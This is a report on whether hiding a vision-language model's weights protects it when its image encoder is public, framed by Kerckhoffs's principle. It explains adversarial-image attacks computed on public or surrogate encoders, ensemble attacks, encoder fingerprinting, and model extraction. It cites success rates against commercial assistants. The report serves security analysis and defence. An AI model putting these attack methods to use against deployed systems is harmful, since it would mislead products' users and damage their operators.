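# Does Hiding the Vision Encoder Protect a Closed Language Model? Kerckhoffs's Principle Applied to Shared Image Components

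## Kerckhoffs's principle and how language models read images

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text, so it can caption a photograph or answer a question about a scanned form. Builders usually assemble one from parts. The vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers, is often a network that another organisation trained and released for anyone to download, though the language model itself may be a trade secret.

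A company that sells an assistant of this kind might keep the weights of its language model, the billions of numbers set by training, on its own servers and let customers reach the model only through a paid interface. For images, it might use CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI published in 2021. An attacker cannot copy the language model but can download CLIP, and may use it to find small changes to a picture that make the assistant describe something that is not there. Hiding the language model, the larger and more expensive part of the system, protects against such pictures only if the attacker needs access to that part to make them. Cryptographers have dealt with a similar question since the nineteenth century.

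### A system the enemy may know

In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published six requirements for military ciphers meant for long-term use in *La cryptographie militaire*. Armies were then sending more and more messages by telegraph. His second requirement, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the English version that Gantmann and Akhawe reprint in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key, the short secret they share, without notes and change it at will.

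Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean secrecy of the material part of the system, not of the key. The material part is the tables, codebooks and machines that many people have to handle and that an army risks losing in every engagement. An army that depends on a secret codebook has to restrict it to a few commanders. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He wrote that the ability to change keys was essential, but that an army would be wrong to count on being able to change them throughout a long campaign.

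Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern statement that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Read more generally, Kerckhoffs's second and third requirements apply to any security system. Each secret is a place where the system can break, so secrets should be few and easy to replace. In this wider sense, a key is the one part of a system that must stay secret and that its owner can easily replace after a leak.

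The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), turned the requirement into a working assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He answered the objection that codebreakers often do not know the system by arguing that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run, since a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out. One can also count ignorance of the system as part of the key. A codebreaker who does not know which of three ciphers produced a message can assign a probability to each and continue the analysis. The defender gains little from this uncertainty. A simple substitution cipher has 26! possible keys, which amounts to about 88 bits of uncertainty (each bit doubles the number of possibilities). Hiding which of three equally likely ciphers is in use adds log₂ 3, or about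 1.6 bits.

The opposite practice is usually called security through obscurity. In MITRE's *CWE-656*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, the term means protection that depends so heavily on obscurity that knowing the algorithm is enough to defeat it. Cryptographers object mainly because little or no protection remains once someone discovers the hidden algorithm. CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity* adds that an attacker who keeps the discovery quiet can go on exploiting it. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two further reasons for hiding keys rather than algorithms. The first is that an owner can use different keys in different places, which limits the damage from any one leak. The second is that the owner can calculate how hard a random key is to guess, which nobody can do for an algorithm.

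Secrecy still has some value. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that concealing the design of an already well-defended system may make attacks harder, because attackers must first work out how the system functions. They object to relying on concealment as the main protection. The security researcher Steven Bellovin, quoted in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, similarly says that designers should assume the enemy has the details but may as well keep them secret, since secrecy is one more obstacle. British codebreakers, for example, lost time on the German Enigma machine because they did not know how its keyboard connected to its rotors. MITRE accepts obscurity as one small part of a layered defence but calls it a significant risk as the primary defence.

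Princeton CITP, summarising the legal scholar Peter Swire, notes that secrecy does little good when a system is easy to probe. A downloaded encoder is easy to probe because the attacker can run it on a private machine as often as necessary, and the company can neither log nor limit the attempts. Concealment can also give a defender early warning, because attackers have to probe a system to learn how it works, but the defender gets no such warning when they probe a copy on their own machine.

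In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence can stay secret, even from attackers who have no direct access to the model. They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but it is far from obvious that a network's weights qualify.

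### One image, from pixels to answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, is a convenient example because its specifications are public. The software first resizes an image to 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image becomes an array of 338,688 numbers. The encoder, a version of CLIP, divides this array into 576 square patches, each 14 pixels on a side. It flattens the 588 numbers in each patch into a list, multiplies the list by a matrix learned in training, and adds information about the patch's position. This produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each patch.

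The embeddings then pass through the layers of a transformer, the same type of network that language models use. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every embedding with a weighted mixture of the others. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the output as a set of visual tokens that capture both local detail and global structure. For example, the token for a patch on a dog's ear also reflects the rest of the dog. A change to the pixels in one corner can therefore shift the tokens for the whole picture.

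CLIP adds one more embedding to the sequence, called the class token, which corresponds to no patch and collects a summary of the entire image as it passes through the layers. The other 576 embeddings are the patch tokens. The class token is enough to sort photographs or search a collection, but a model that must read a street sign in the background needs finer detail. LLaVA-1.5 takes the patch tokens from the encoder's second-to-last layer and passes on only those. An attack that changes only the class token would therefore change an output that LLaVA-1.5 does not use.

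The language model cannot use these tokens directly, because its own embeddings of words have a different length (4,096 numbers in the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5) and a different layout. A small network of two layers, the projector, converts each patch token into that format. The language model then receives the converted tokens in one sequence with the words of the user's question, and produces its answer a piece at a time. The whole path fits in one line:

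y = L(M(f(x)), t)

Here x is the image as an array of pixel values, f is the vision encoder, and f(x) is the list of embeddings it produces. M is the projector and t is the text, which includes the user's question and any instructions the company adds. L is the language model and y is its answer. Some models feed the image in at several layers of L instead of placing it before the question, but the order of the parts is usually the same.

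Of the three networks, builders most often take f from a public source. M is specific to each product because it has to fit a particular encoder to a particular language model, and only the makers of open models release it. L may be open or closed, and the company's is closed.

Builders also tend to leave f frozen, meaning they do not change its weights while training the other parts. LLaVA-1.5's developers trained the projector first and then the projector and language model together, with CLIP frozen throughout. Their model's encoder therefore has exactly the same weights as the one OpenAI released. The developers of Qwen-VL, a 2023 model from Alibaba, however, started from a public encoder and trained it further.

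In this formula, the image reaches the answer only through f, which is why a frozen public encoder is a concern. If two images had exactly the same f(x), no choice of M or L could distinguish them, even if the company kept both secret. In practice, an attacker can only bring the embeddings of one image close to those of another, and the hidden parts may amplify or remove the remaining difference. Experiments are needed to determine how often the attack still works. The argument assumes that the product does not process the image in any other way, such as with a separate program that reads printed text.

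Some vision-language models have no encoder f. Zhou (2026), in *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, studied two of them, Gemma4 and Fuyu, which feed image patches straight into the language model. Zhou trained decoders to reconstruct images from the visual tokens and tested them on pictures that contained access codes. The exact code was among the decoder's top candidates in 21 of 24 cases for Gemma4 and 22 of 24 for Fuyu. For Qwen3-VL and InternVL, which have encoders, the count was 0 of 24, although the decoders could still locate the region containing the code. These results suggest that an encoder preserves what a picture is about and weakens the pixel-level detail. An attacker can still choose small pixel changes that alter what the encoder preserves.

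### CLIP and SigLIP

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training. It is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet. The aim of training was to give a picture and its own caption similar embeddings. For a batch of pictures and captions, let s(i, j) be the similarity between picture i and caption j, multiplied by a scale factor that the networks also learn. The penalty for picture i is

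−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

which is small only when the picture's own caption scores well above all the other captions in the batch. The same penalty applies in the other direction, from each caption to the pictures. After training, the text network is useful for search and classification, but the builder of a vision-language model generally keeps the image network alone.

SigLIP, which Google researchers released in 2023, uses CLIP's two-network design with a simpler penalty. It treats each combination of picture and caption as a separate yes-or-no question and estimates the probability of a match as σ(s(i, j) + b), where b is a learned offset and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula contains no sum over the whole batch, training needs less memory and works better with small batches. A final layer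 computes the summary of the image from the patch tokens, without a class token like CLIP's.

Builders reuse these encoders partly because training one takes a lot of computation. OpenAI needed 12 days on 256 graphics processors to train its largest CLIP image transformer, while LLaVA-1.5's developers reused that encoder and trained everything else in about a day on eight processors. These encoders are also easier to connect to a language model. CLIP and SigLIP learned to place images according to what people write about them, so the structure of their embeddings already relates to language, and a small projector is enough to make the connection. An encoder that had learned only to sort images into a fixed list of classes would leave more work for the projector.

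As a result, many products can contain the same vision encoder. Google's PaliGemma and Gemma 3 both process images with versions of SigLIP, and many academic models use the same few releases of CLIP. An attacker who studies one of these encoders learns something about every system that contains it.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly to make a model misread it. Carlini and colleagues define this formally. Given an ordinary image x, a measure D of the distance between two images, and a small limit ε, an altered image x′ is adversarial if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model gets x′ wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, while a targeted attack must cause the error the attacker chose, such as mistaking a photograph of a cat for a bus.

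In work on images, D is commonly the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), and ε is then the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 is typical. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3 per cent of the full range. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a blue value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values cannot fall below zero. Most people would miss such a shift in one pixel's shade. But the attacker may change all 338,688 values of a LLaVA-1.5 image at once, each in whichever direction helps most, and the small effects can add up inside the encoder.

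Real attackers don't have to stay within the limit ε. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of limit a highly restricted model of the threats systems face, but defend it because it makes results measurable. They also think a system that fails within such a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, while success within it guarantees much less.

Attackers use the gradient to find which way to change each pixel value. They define a loss, a number that falls as the output approaches what they want. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel value, and a computer calculates it in one backward pass through the network. That pass requires the weights of every network between the pixels and the point where the attacker measures the loss. If the attacker measures the loss on the answer y, the attack is end-to-end and requires the weights of f, M and L. An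 encoder-only attack measures the loss on the embeddings f(x) and requires only the weights of f, which is why a public encoder matters even when the rest of the system is closed.

An attacker who lacks even f can compute the attack on another encoder, called a surrogate encoder, and hope that the image also works on the target. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one used to compute it. Transfer is possible because networks with similar designs and training data often respond to the same changes, but it is less reliable than an attack computed on the target itself.

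Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge into white-box, grey-box and black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but may be able to send queries and see the replies. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as a company's exact encoder but not its projector or language model. Researchers do not always use these labels in the same way, so it is safer to check which weights the attacker had in each experiment. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence that withstands white-box attacks will also withstand black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

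### Three cases

How much the company's secrecy helps depends on what it did with the encoder. If it took a public encoder and left it frozen, the attacker has f itself. The attacker can then compute every embedding that the product computes, given the same image resizing and other preprocessing. The attacker can also compute exact gradients through f, and has to guess only how M and L will process the result.

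The company may instead have started from a public encoder and fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further on its own data. The product then contains a private version of the encoder, and the attacker has only the public one. Their weights differ throughout, but the two encoders may still be nearly the same overall, which would make the public one an unusually good surrogate. How good depends on how much fine-tuning changed the encoder, and a company that fine-tuned it to improve accuracy had no particular reason to change it much.

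A company may also say nothing about its encoder, which could be an unmodified copy of CLIP, a fine-tuned SigLIP, or a network that the company trained from scratch and never released. If the encoder is one of thirty public ones, all equally likely, hiding its name adds just under 5 bits of uncertainty by Shannon's measure, and an attacker can try all thirty. If the company trained its own encoder, an attacker without a copy has to rely on transfer from surrogates or on what they can learn by querying the product.

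## Deciding whether hidden weights count as a key

The company keeps a different secret in each of these cases. If it uses a frozen public encoder, the secret is the projector and the language model. If it fine-tuned the encoder, the secret also includes the changes that fine-tuning made to the public weights. If it doesn't disclose anything about its encoder, the secret may be a network that nobody else has, or only the name of one that anybody can download. Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to depend on a secret that can serve as a key, so the first step is to identify exactly what the company is hiding.

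### Three tests for a key

A modern cipher such as AES, which protects much of the traffic on the web, shows what a key has to do. An attacker who knows everything about the system except the key can only guess, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If the key leaks, its owner can generate another in a fraction of a second. The owner draws it at random, so nothing public gives any hint of it. These properties supply three tests for any other secret:

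- Knowledge: knowing everything except the secret does not help the attacker.
- Replacement: the owner can replace the secret cheaply after a leak.
- Independence: the secret is unrelated to public material.

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues set similar conditions for anything a defender wants to hide. The defender should be able to generate a new secret efficiently, and an attacker should learn nothing about the current one by querying the system. Random numbers that a defence draws afresh for every image qualify, even if the attacker knows how the defence draws them. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

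A company with a frozen public encoder fails the knowledge test because the attacker already has the encoder, f. The company could retrain its projector with fairly little compute, but the new projector would receive the same embeddings as the old one, so the weakness would remain. The projector also depends on public material, since the company fitted it to a public network.

The fine-tuned encoder fails the independence test because it started from weights that the attacker can download. Whether it passes the knowledge test depends on how often an attack computed on the public version still works on the private one, which has to be measured. Another round of fine-tuning would cost less than training from scratch, but it would start from the same public weights, and the company would probably have to adjust the projector and language model to match.

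An encoder that the company trained from scratch comes closest to a key. Its weights began as random numbers, and nobody outside the company has a copy. But it is expensive to replace and only partly independent of public material. The company probably trained it on pictures and captions much like those used for CLIP and SigLIP, and an attacker can exploit whatever it has in common with those models.

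### A secret of five bits

If the undisclosed encoder is one of 32 public checkpoints (saved sets of weights), its identity holds at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits, and it holds that much only if all 32 are equally likely. If the attacker gives one popular release of CLIP a probability of one half and divides the rest evenly among the other 31, the uncertainty falls to about 3.5 bits.The attacker does not have to try the candidates one by one, because a single image can target several of them. To make one, the attacker looks for a single perturbation δ that keeps the total loss low across all of them:

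minimise Σᵢ ℓᵢ(fᵢ(x + δ)), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

Here fᵢ is one of the candidate encoders, and ℓᵢ is small when the image produces the output the attacker wants from that encoder. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, computed an attack of this type on three public encoders, one of them a SigLIP, with a budget of 8/255. They used 1,000 photographs and counted a success when a commercial model named the wrong object they had chosen. The attack succeeded 78.5 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 13.5 per cent of the time against Claude 3.7. Hiding the encoder therefore did little to protect GPT-4o, but the result for Claude shows that a few public encoders are not enough to attack every product reliably.

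An attacker may also be able to find out which encoder a service uses. In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) made test images for each candidate encoder by adjusting random pixels until the candidate gave the image nearly the same embedding as a photograph. They then sent the photograph and the test images to the service. If the service responds to them alike, it probably contains that candidate, because a different encoder would give them dissimilar embeddings. They identified the encoder in 16 of 18 image classifiers, choosing from six candidates, and the right version of CLIP in LLaVA-1.5, choosing from seven candidates.

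They estimated the cost at no more than $100 per candidate, or $3,200 for a list of 32. Most of that is for a million queries to a candidate encoder that the attacker can reach only through a paid interface. If the encoder is downloadable, the attacker can compute gradients directly. The service under attack receives far fewer images, about 50 per candidate in the classifier tests.

The method works less well when the right encoder is missing from the list. Fu and colleagues removed it in six tests, and in one of them the method named a wrong encoder. This may understate the error rate, because they accepted a candidate only if its score was more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and with five candidates left, the highest possible score is about 1.79. A longer list would raise that limit and leave more room for false matches. They also tested only frozen encoders, so their results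 do not show whether the method recognises a fine-tuned one.

### Long and guarded, but shared

Private weights resemble a key in some respects. An encoder with 300 million 16-bit weights takes up 4.8 billion bits, too many to guess. A company can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, and a competitor would have to spend heavily to train an equivalent. *MLCapsule* (2018), a scheme for running a provider's model offline on the customer's side, formally treats weights like a key. It splits a model into a definition and secret weights, and uses a standard of secrecy from cryptography, under which no efficient adversary should be able to tell the real system from a simulated one. But this standard concerns whether the weights leak, and an attacker may be able to compute a harmful image without them.

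The number of bits in an encoder's weights is a misleading measure of how much protection hiding them gives. An encryption key with one wrong bit is useless, but an attacker may succeed with an encoder that only roughly matches the hidden one. Separately trained encoders often behave alike, and the value of the secret depends much more on how similar they are, which experiments can measure, than on the size of the weights.

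*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compares learning a network's weights through queries with a chosen-plaintext attack, in which a codebreaker picks messages and sees how the cipher encrypts them. Ciphers are designed to withstand this attack, but developers design neural networks mainly to be accurate, which can require the opposite of what a cryptographer wants. For example, a good encoder should give two photographs of the same dog similar embeddings, while the functions that cryptographers use to authenticate messages should make it hard to find two inputs with the same output.

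Unlike cipher keys, the weights are also the same for every customer, so a leak exposes everyone who uses the product. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) mentions that an insider could leak the model, or someone with a device that runs it could reverse-engineer the software. The company would then have to train a new encoder, fit the projector and probably the language model to its embeddings, and retest the whole product. Until then, it would have to keep running the exposed encoder or stop accepting images.

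Private weights are therefore worth guarding, but they make a poor key. Some defences have a small secret that the owner can change at will, and these fit Kerckhoffs's principle better.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Researchers who study adversarial examples adopted Kerckhoffs's principle after many defences had failed. Biggio and Roli (2017) describe an early case in *Wild Patterns*. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a machine-learning detector for malicious PDF files and then tried to evade it. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files they tested. They suggested that the detector was robust because it passed each file's features through a complicated transformation that was hard to invert.

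Biggio and Roli's group realised that an attacker could use the gradient to find which changes to the input would alter the result, without inverting the transformation. They used it to evade classifiers of the same type, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the method to show that PDF detectors like their own were vulnerable after all. Biggio and Roli conclude that surviving an attack designed for a different system is not useful evidence of security against a stronger attack. They recommend that designers simulate attacks before releasing a system, including a worst case in which the attacker knows the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights.

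Similar mistakes were still common five years later. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the network. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were missing, random or numerically unstable, which made the usual attacks fail even though adversarial images still existed. New attacks designed to work around these obstacles broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

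One of their techniques shows why knowing the defence matters so much. Several defences clean an image with a function g before classifying it, and g has no usable gradient. Because g changes the image only slightly, the attacker can run it as normal when computing the output but treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This gradient is inexact but accurate enough over many steps. For defences that alter each image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, knowing the distribution but not the particular draw. The 2019 guidelines permit this sort of secret, but the defence still fails.

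The two defences that did not depend on faulty gradients both trained the network on adversarial images. One of them gave partial protection without relying on secrecy, as its network still classified 47 per cent of test images correctly against an attacker who had the weights and could change each pixel by up to about 8/255.

Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a rule that a defence should be evaluated against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that defence by someone who knows how it works. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had once tested such an attacker to show how weak some defences were, but Carlini and colleagues discourage citing that work as a precedent.

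Researchers have since applied the rule to defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) cites Kerckhoffs for the assumption that the adversary knows the design and has enough computing power. It adds that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours should not count as secure just because the attack takes a lot of computation. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) traces the rule from the 2018 work to the present and points out that evaluators have agreed on what they may hide from the attacker, but not on what information they may give the defence while scoring it.

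Researchers differ on whether to assume that the attacker knows the weights. Biggio and Roli do in their worst case, as do Athalye and colleagues. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests defences for AI systems that browse the web, the attacker knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights or gradients. That may be realistic for a defence whose weights are private, but it would understate the danger to a product with a public encoder, because the attacker has some of the weights. The test should give the attacker everything a real attacker could download.

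### What queries can recover

A secret may be safe on the company's servers and still leak through the product's answers. The clearest evidence comes from services that sell embeddings: the customer sends an image and receives the encoder's output. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, showed that a customer can use these outputs to train a copy. If f is the provider's encoder and f′ is the copy, they minimise the average over a set of images of

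d(f(x), f′(x)) + λ d(f(x), f′(A(x)))

where d is the distance between two embeddings, A flips or recolours the image at random, and λ sets the weight of the second term. A good encoder gives an image and its recoloured version almost the same embedding. The thief can therefore reuse one paid answer for many altered versions of the same picture.

Liu and colleagues copied a version of CLIP using 113,000 images and about 54 hours on a single graphics processor. They report that the original took 432 hours on 592 processors. In tests on handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs, classifiers built on the copy were at least 93 per cent as accurate as those built on CLIP. CLIP was already public, but the company Clarifai's encoder was not. Copying that encoder took 5,000 queries and cost $16, and the copy reached at least 95 per cent of the original's accuracy on the same four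 tests.

Making the encoder's outputs less precise did not prevent theft. In one test by Liu and colleagues, rounding every number in the embeddings to one decimal place lowered the accuracy of an honest customer's traffic-sign classifier from 75 to 66 per cent, while a classifier built on the stolen copy stayed at 75. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) describes a similar copying method, and *BESA* (2025) extends such theft to encoders whose providers deliberately alter the outputs.

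These attacks all need the embeddings, and an assistant that answers questions about pictures returns only text. A copy that classifies traffic signs well may also be a poor surrogate for computing adversarial images. The results show that a company that wants to keep its encoder secret should not offer it as a separate embedding service, but not that anyone can copy the encoder through a chat window.

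Attackers have recovered exact information from language models themselves. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W to produce a score for each word piece in the vocabulary. Since h is much smaller than the number of word pieces, the scores can vary in only h independent directions. An attacker who collects more than h complete sets of scores can find h by counting those directions, then compute W up to an unknown h × h transformation. The attack gave h = 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers also found h for GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its whole matrix would cost under $2,000.

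The attack depended on interfaces that revealed the probabilities of word pieces and let users adjust their scores. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers informed them. The attack recovered one layer, at the opposite end of the system from the vision encoder. Earlier methods that recover a network layer by layer do not scale to production language models, partly because they require simpler components and more precise outputs.

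Text answers alone can reveal some facts about the image pathway. Hu and colleagues asked models to count the cells in coloured grids. When the edges of the cells line up exactly with the edges of the encoder's patches, no patch contains a boundary, so the model often miscounts. They varied the cell size, noted where accuracy dropped, and inferred that Claude 3.7 used 14-pixel patches and that GPT-4o used 16-pixel patches and a fixed input size of 512 by 512 pixels. They could check the method directly only on open models such as Qwen. A small run cost roughly $10 to $50.

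Attacks became somewhat stronger when Hu and colleagues adapted their images to the inferred resizing. The success rate rose from 78.5 to 86.5 per cent on GPT-4o and from 13.5 to 18.5 per cent on Claude 3.7. A service can block the measurement by resizing images at random or cropping them according to their content. Even without these defences, the method recovers only a few settings and none of the encoder's weights. So a privately trained encoder behind a text-only interface can stay secret for some time, at least against these methods, though an attacker may not need access to it.

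### Other reasons to withhold weights

A company may have good reasons to hide its weights besides preventing attacks with adversarial images. Carlini and colleagues noted in their extraction work that OpenAI attributed its silence about GPT-4's design to competition and to the safety implications of large models. Weights are expensive to produce, and a rival who obtained them could offer the same service without paying for the training. Anyone who holds a language model's weights can also train it further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. A published vision encoder doesn't let outsiders do this, so withholding the language model prevents harmful fine-tuning even when it does little against adversarial images.

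A public encoder can, however, make the private part of a product easier to copy. Fu and colleagues tried to copy an image classifier by sending it 50,000 images and training a substitute on its outputs. When they built the substitute on the same public encoder, it reached 91 per cent accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. A substitute built on a different encoder reached 77 per cent, and a network trained from scratch reached 19 per cent. A classifier is much simpler than a language model, so these figures do not carry over directly, but they show that the choice of encoder can affect how easy a model is to copy as well as how easy it is to deceive.

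Secrecy also affects who looks for weaknesses. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who choose between open systems, which are free to examine, and closed ones, which are costly. Malicious hackers usually gain more from a discovery than those who report it, so they are more willing to pay the cost. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, the first person to find a system's flaw is more likely to exploit it if the system is closed than if it is open. The proof requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems at no cost.

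It also assumes that reported flaws get repaired. This is reasonable for ordinary software, which the owner can patch, but a company that learns of an adversarial image cannot fix its encoder by changing a line of code. Openness would still help the company find out how serious the problem is.

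## Finding out where a model's encoder came from

To decide which of the three cases a product belongs to, a tester must find out which encoder it runs and whether anyone can download exactly the same weights.

Where an encoder came from does not determine who can obtain it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained the encoder of its Kimi K3 model from scratch and then released it with the rest of the model. AI4Industry, a third party, now offers that encoder as a separate download called *MoonViT-V2*. A closed product that used this file unchanged would have a public encoder, even though Moonshot did not start from CLIP or SigLIP to make it.

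### Evidence, from strongest to weakest

The builder's records are the best evidence, because they can identify the exact file the builder started from and every change since. A technical report by the model's maker is the next best. It usually covers the encoder's design and training but may leave out the starting checkpoint. A configuration file, which developers publish with a model's weights so that software can load them, lists the encoder's type and dimensions and sometimes names a checkpoint, but it rarely shows whether anyone trained that checkpoint further. Inference from the model's behaviour is the weakest evidence.

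If the weights are public, anyone can check these descriptions by subtracting the suspected original's weights from those of the model's encoder. A difference of zero in every layer means the maker left the encoder unchanged.

The dimensions alone can sometimes rule a candidate out. In its *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google describes an encoder with 27 layers, embeddings of d = 1,152 numbers and an inner width of m = 4,304. SigLIP-SO400M, a popular public release, has the same dimensions, so one might conclude that Google started from it. But a layer of SigLIP contains four attention matrices of size d × d and two further matrices of size d × m, which gives

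27 × (4d² + 2dm) ≈ 411 million weights

and Google reports 550 million. A third d × m matrix in each layer, which many newer transformers have, would bring the total to about 545 million. The two networks therefore probably differ in design, and Gemma 4's encoder is not an unmodified copy. Google names no starting checkpoint, so it remains possible that some of the weights came from SigLIP.

The wording of a report can also mislead. Google fine-tuned the SigLIP encoder in Gemma 3 on data from visual assistant tasks and then froze it while training the language model, so a "frozen" encoder may differ from the public one. In *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the Korean company NAVER describes adopting the encoder architecture of Qwen2.5-VL, but a company can adopt an architecture and train new weights for it.

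### Models with a documented encoder

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) lists the encoders of six open models. Two versions of LLaVA use CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer (ViT) with 14-pixel patches. Hugging Face's Idefics3 uses SigLIP-SO400M. Zhang describes the encoders of three Qwen models as natively trained, meaning Alibaba trained them itself. This is right for Qwen2.5-VL, but Alibaba's report on Qwen3-VL describes further training from public SigLIP 2 checkpoints. A maker's report is therefore better evidence than another researcher's summary.

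Several makers described their encoders in 2026. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI explains that it started from SigLIP, trained the encoder to produce captions on about a trillion tokens, and then trained the encoder and language model together on another 15 trillion. Its earlier encoder in the same line, *MoonViT-SO-400M*, also started from SigLIP. For *Kimi K3* (2026), released in July, the company started from random weights instead. According to AI4Industry, this avoided the sudden jumps in gradients that contrastively trained starting weights had caused at that scale.

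The Shanghai AI Laboratory trained the encoder of *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) contrastively, as OpenAI did with CLIP, on about 300 million image-text pairs. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), a model for robots and other physical systems, has two visual encoders. The first interprets images, and NVIDIA trained it jointly with the main model. The second supports video generation and is a frozen component of Wan2.2, an earlier public model. A record that listed only the first would leave out a part an attacker may be able to download.

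Outsiders cannot safely assume that a maker froze its encoder, or that it trained the encoder further. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which describes a model that produces embeddings for search, notes that experiments have given conflicting results on whether freezing the encoder is better for vision-language models. In the paper's own comparison, training Gemma 4's encoder further greatly improved results on tasks that combine images and text.

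In the table, a dash means that the source named in the last column does not settle the point.

| Model and date | Encoder | Starting point | Later training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel version | OpenAI's CLIP | Frozen | Fu and colleagues |
| Idefics3 (2024) | SigLIP-SO400M | Google's SigLIP | – | Zhang |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | Alibaba's own ViT | Alibaba's own training | – | Zhang |
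| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think (January 2026) | ViT with Qwen2.5-VL's design | – | Trained throughout | *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* |
| Kimi K2.5 (February 2026) | MoonViT-3D | SigLIP-SO-400M | Trained further, alone and with the language model | *Kimi K2.5* |
| Intern-S1-Pro (March 2026) | Native-resolution ViT | – | Contrastive training | *Intern-S1-Pro* |
| Cosmos 3 (June 2026) | ViT for interpreting images | A pre-trained ViT | Trained with the main model | *Cosmos 3* |
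| Gemma 4 (July 2026), except the 12B version, which has no separate encoder | ViT with 150 or 550 million weights | No checkpoint named | Frozen in pre-training | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | MoonViT-V2, 401 million weights | Random weights | Trained with the language model | AI4Industry |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 (October 2026) | Gemma 4's ViT | Gemma 4 | Trained further | *EmbeddingGemma 2* |

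A model's name is a poor guide to its encoder's origin, because developers change their approach between versions. Moonshot AI did so within about five months. Alibaba started from a public encoder for the first Qwen-VL, trained its own for Qwen2.5-VL, and went back to a public one for Qwen3-VL. A tester therefore needs evidence about the exact version a product uses.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

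The table leaves out the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, about which this report has limited information. Their absence does not mean that their makers disclose nothing. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's design, but it may have published details about later models. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (Hill, 2026) describes commercial image-editing systems, including OpenAI's gpt-image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, as black boxes without public documentation of their architecture. Hill did not study the companies' chat models.

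Google documents its open Gemma models in some detail. It states that Gemma 4 splits text into tokens the same way Gemini does, but the report doesn't link their vision encoders, so it would be a mistake to infer Gemini's encoder from Gemma's.

The only evidence about Anthropic's encoder is an estimate by Hu and colleagues, from the grid-counting experiment, that Claude 3.7 used 14-pixel patches. That patch size would fit CLIP ViT-L/14, but it would fit Kimi K3's encoder equally well, and Moonshot AI trained that encoder from scratch.

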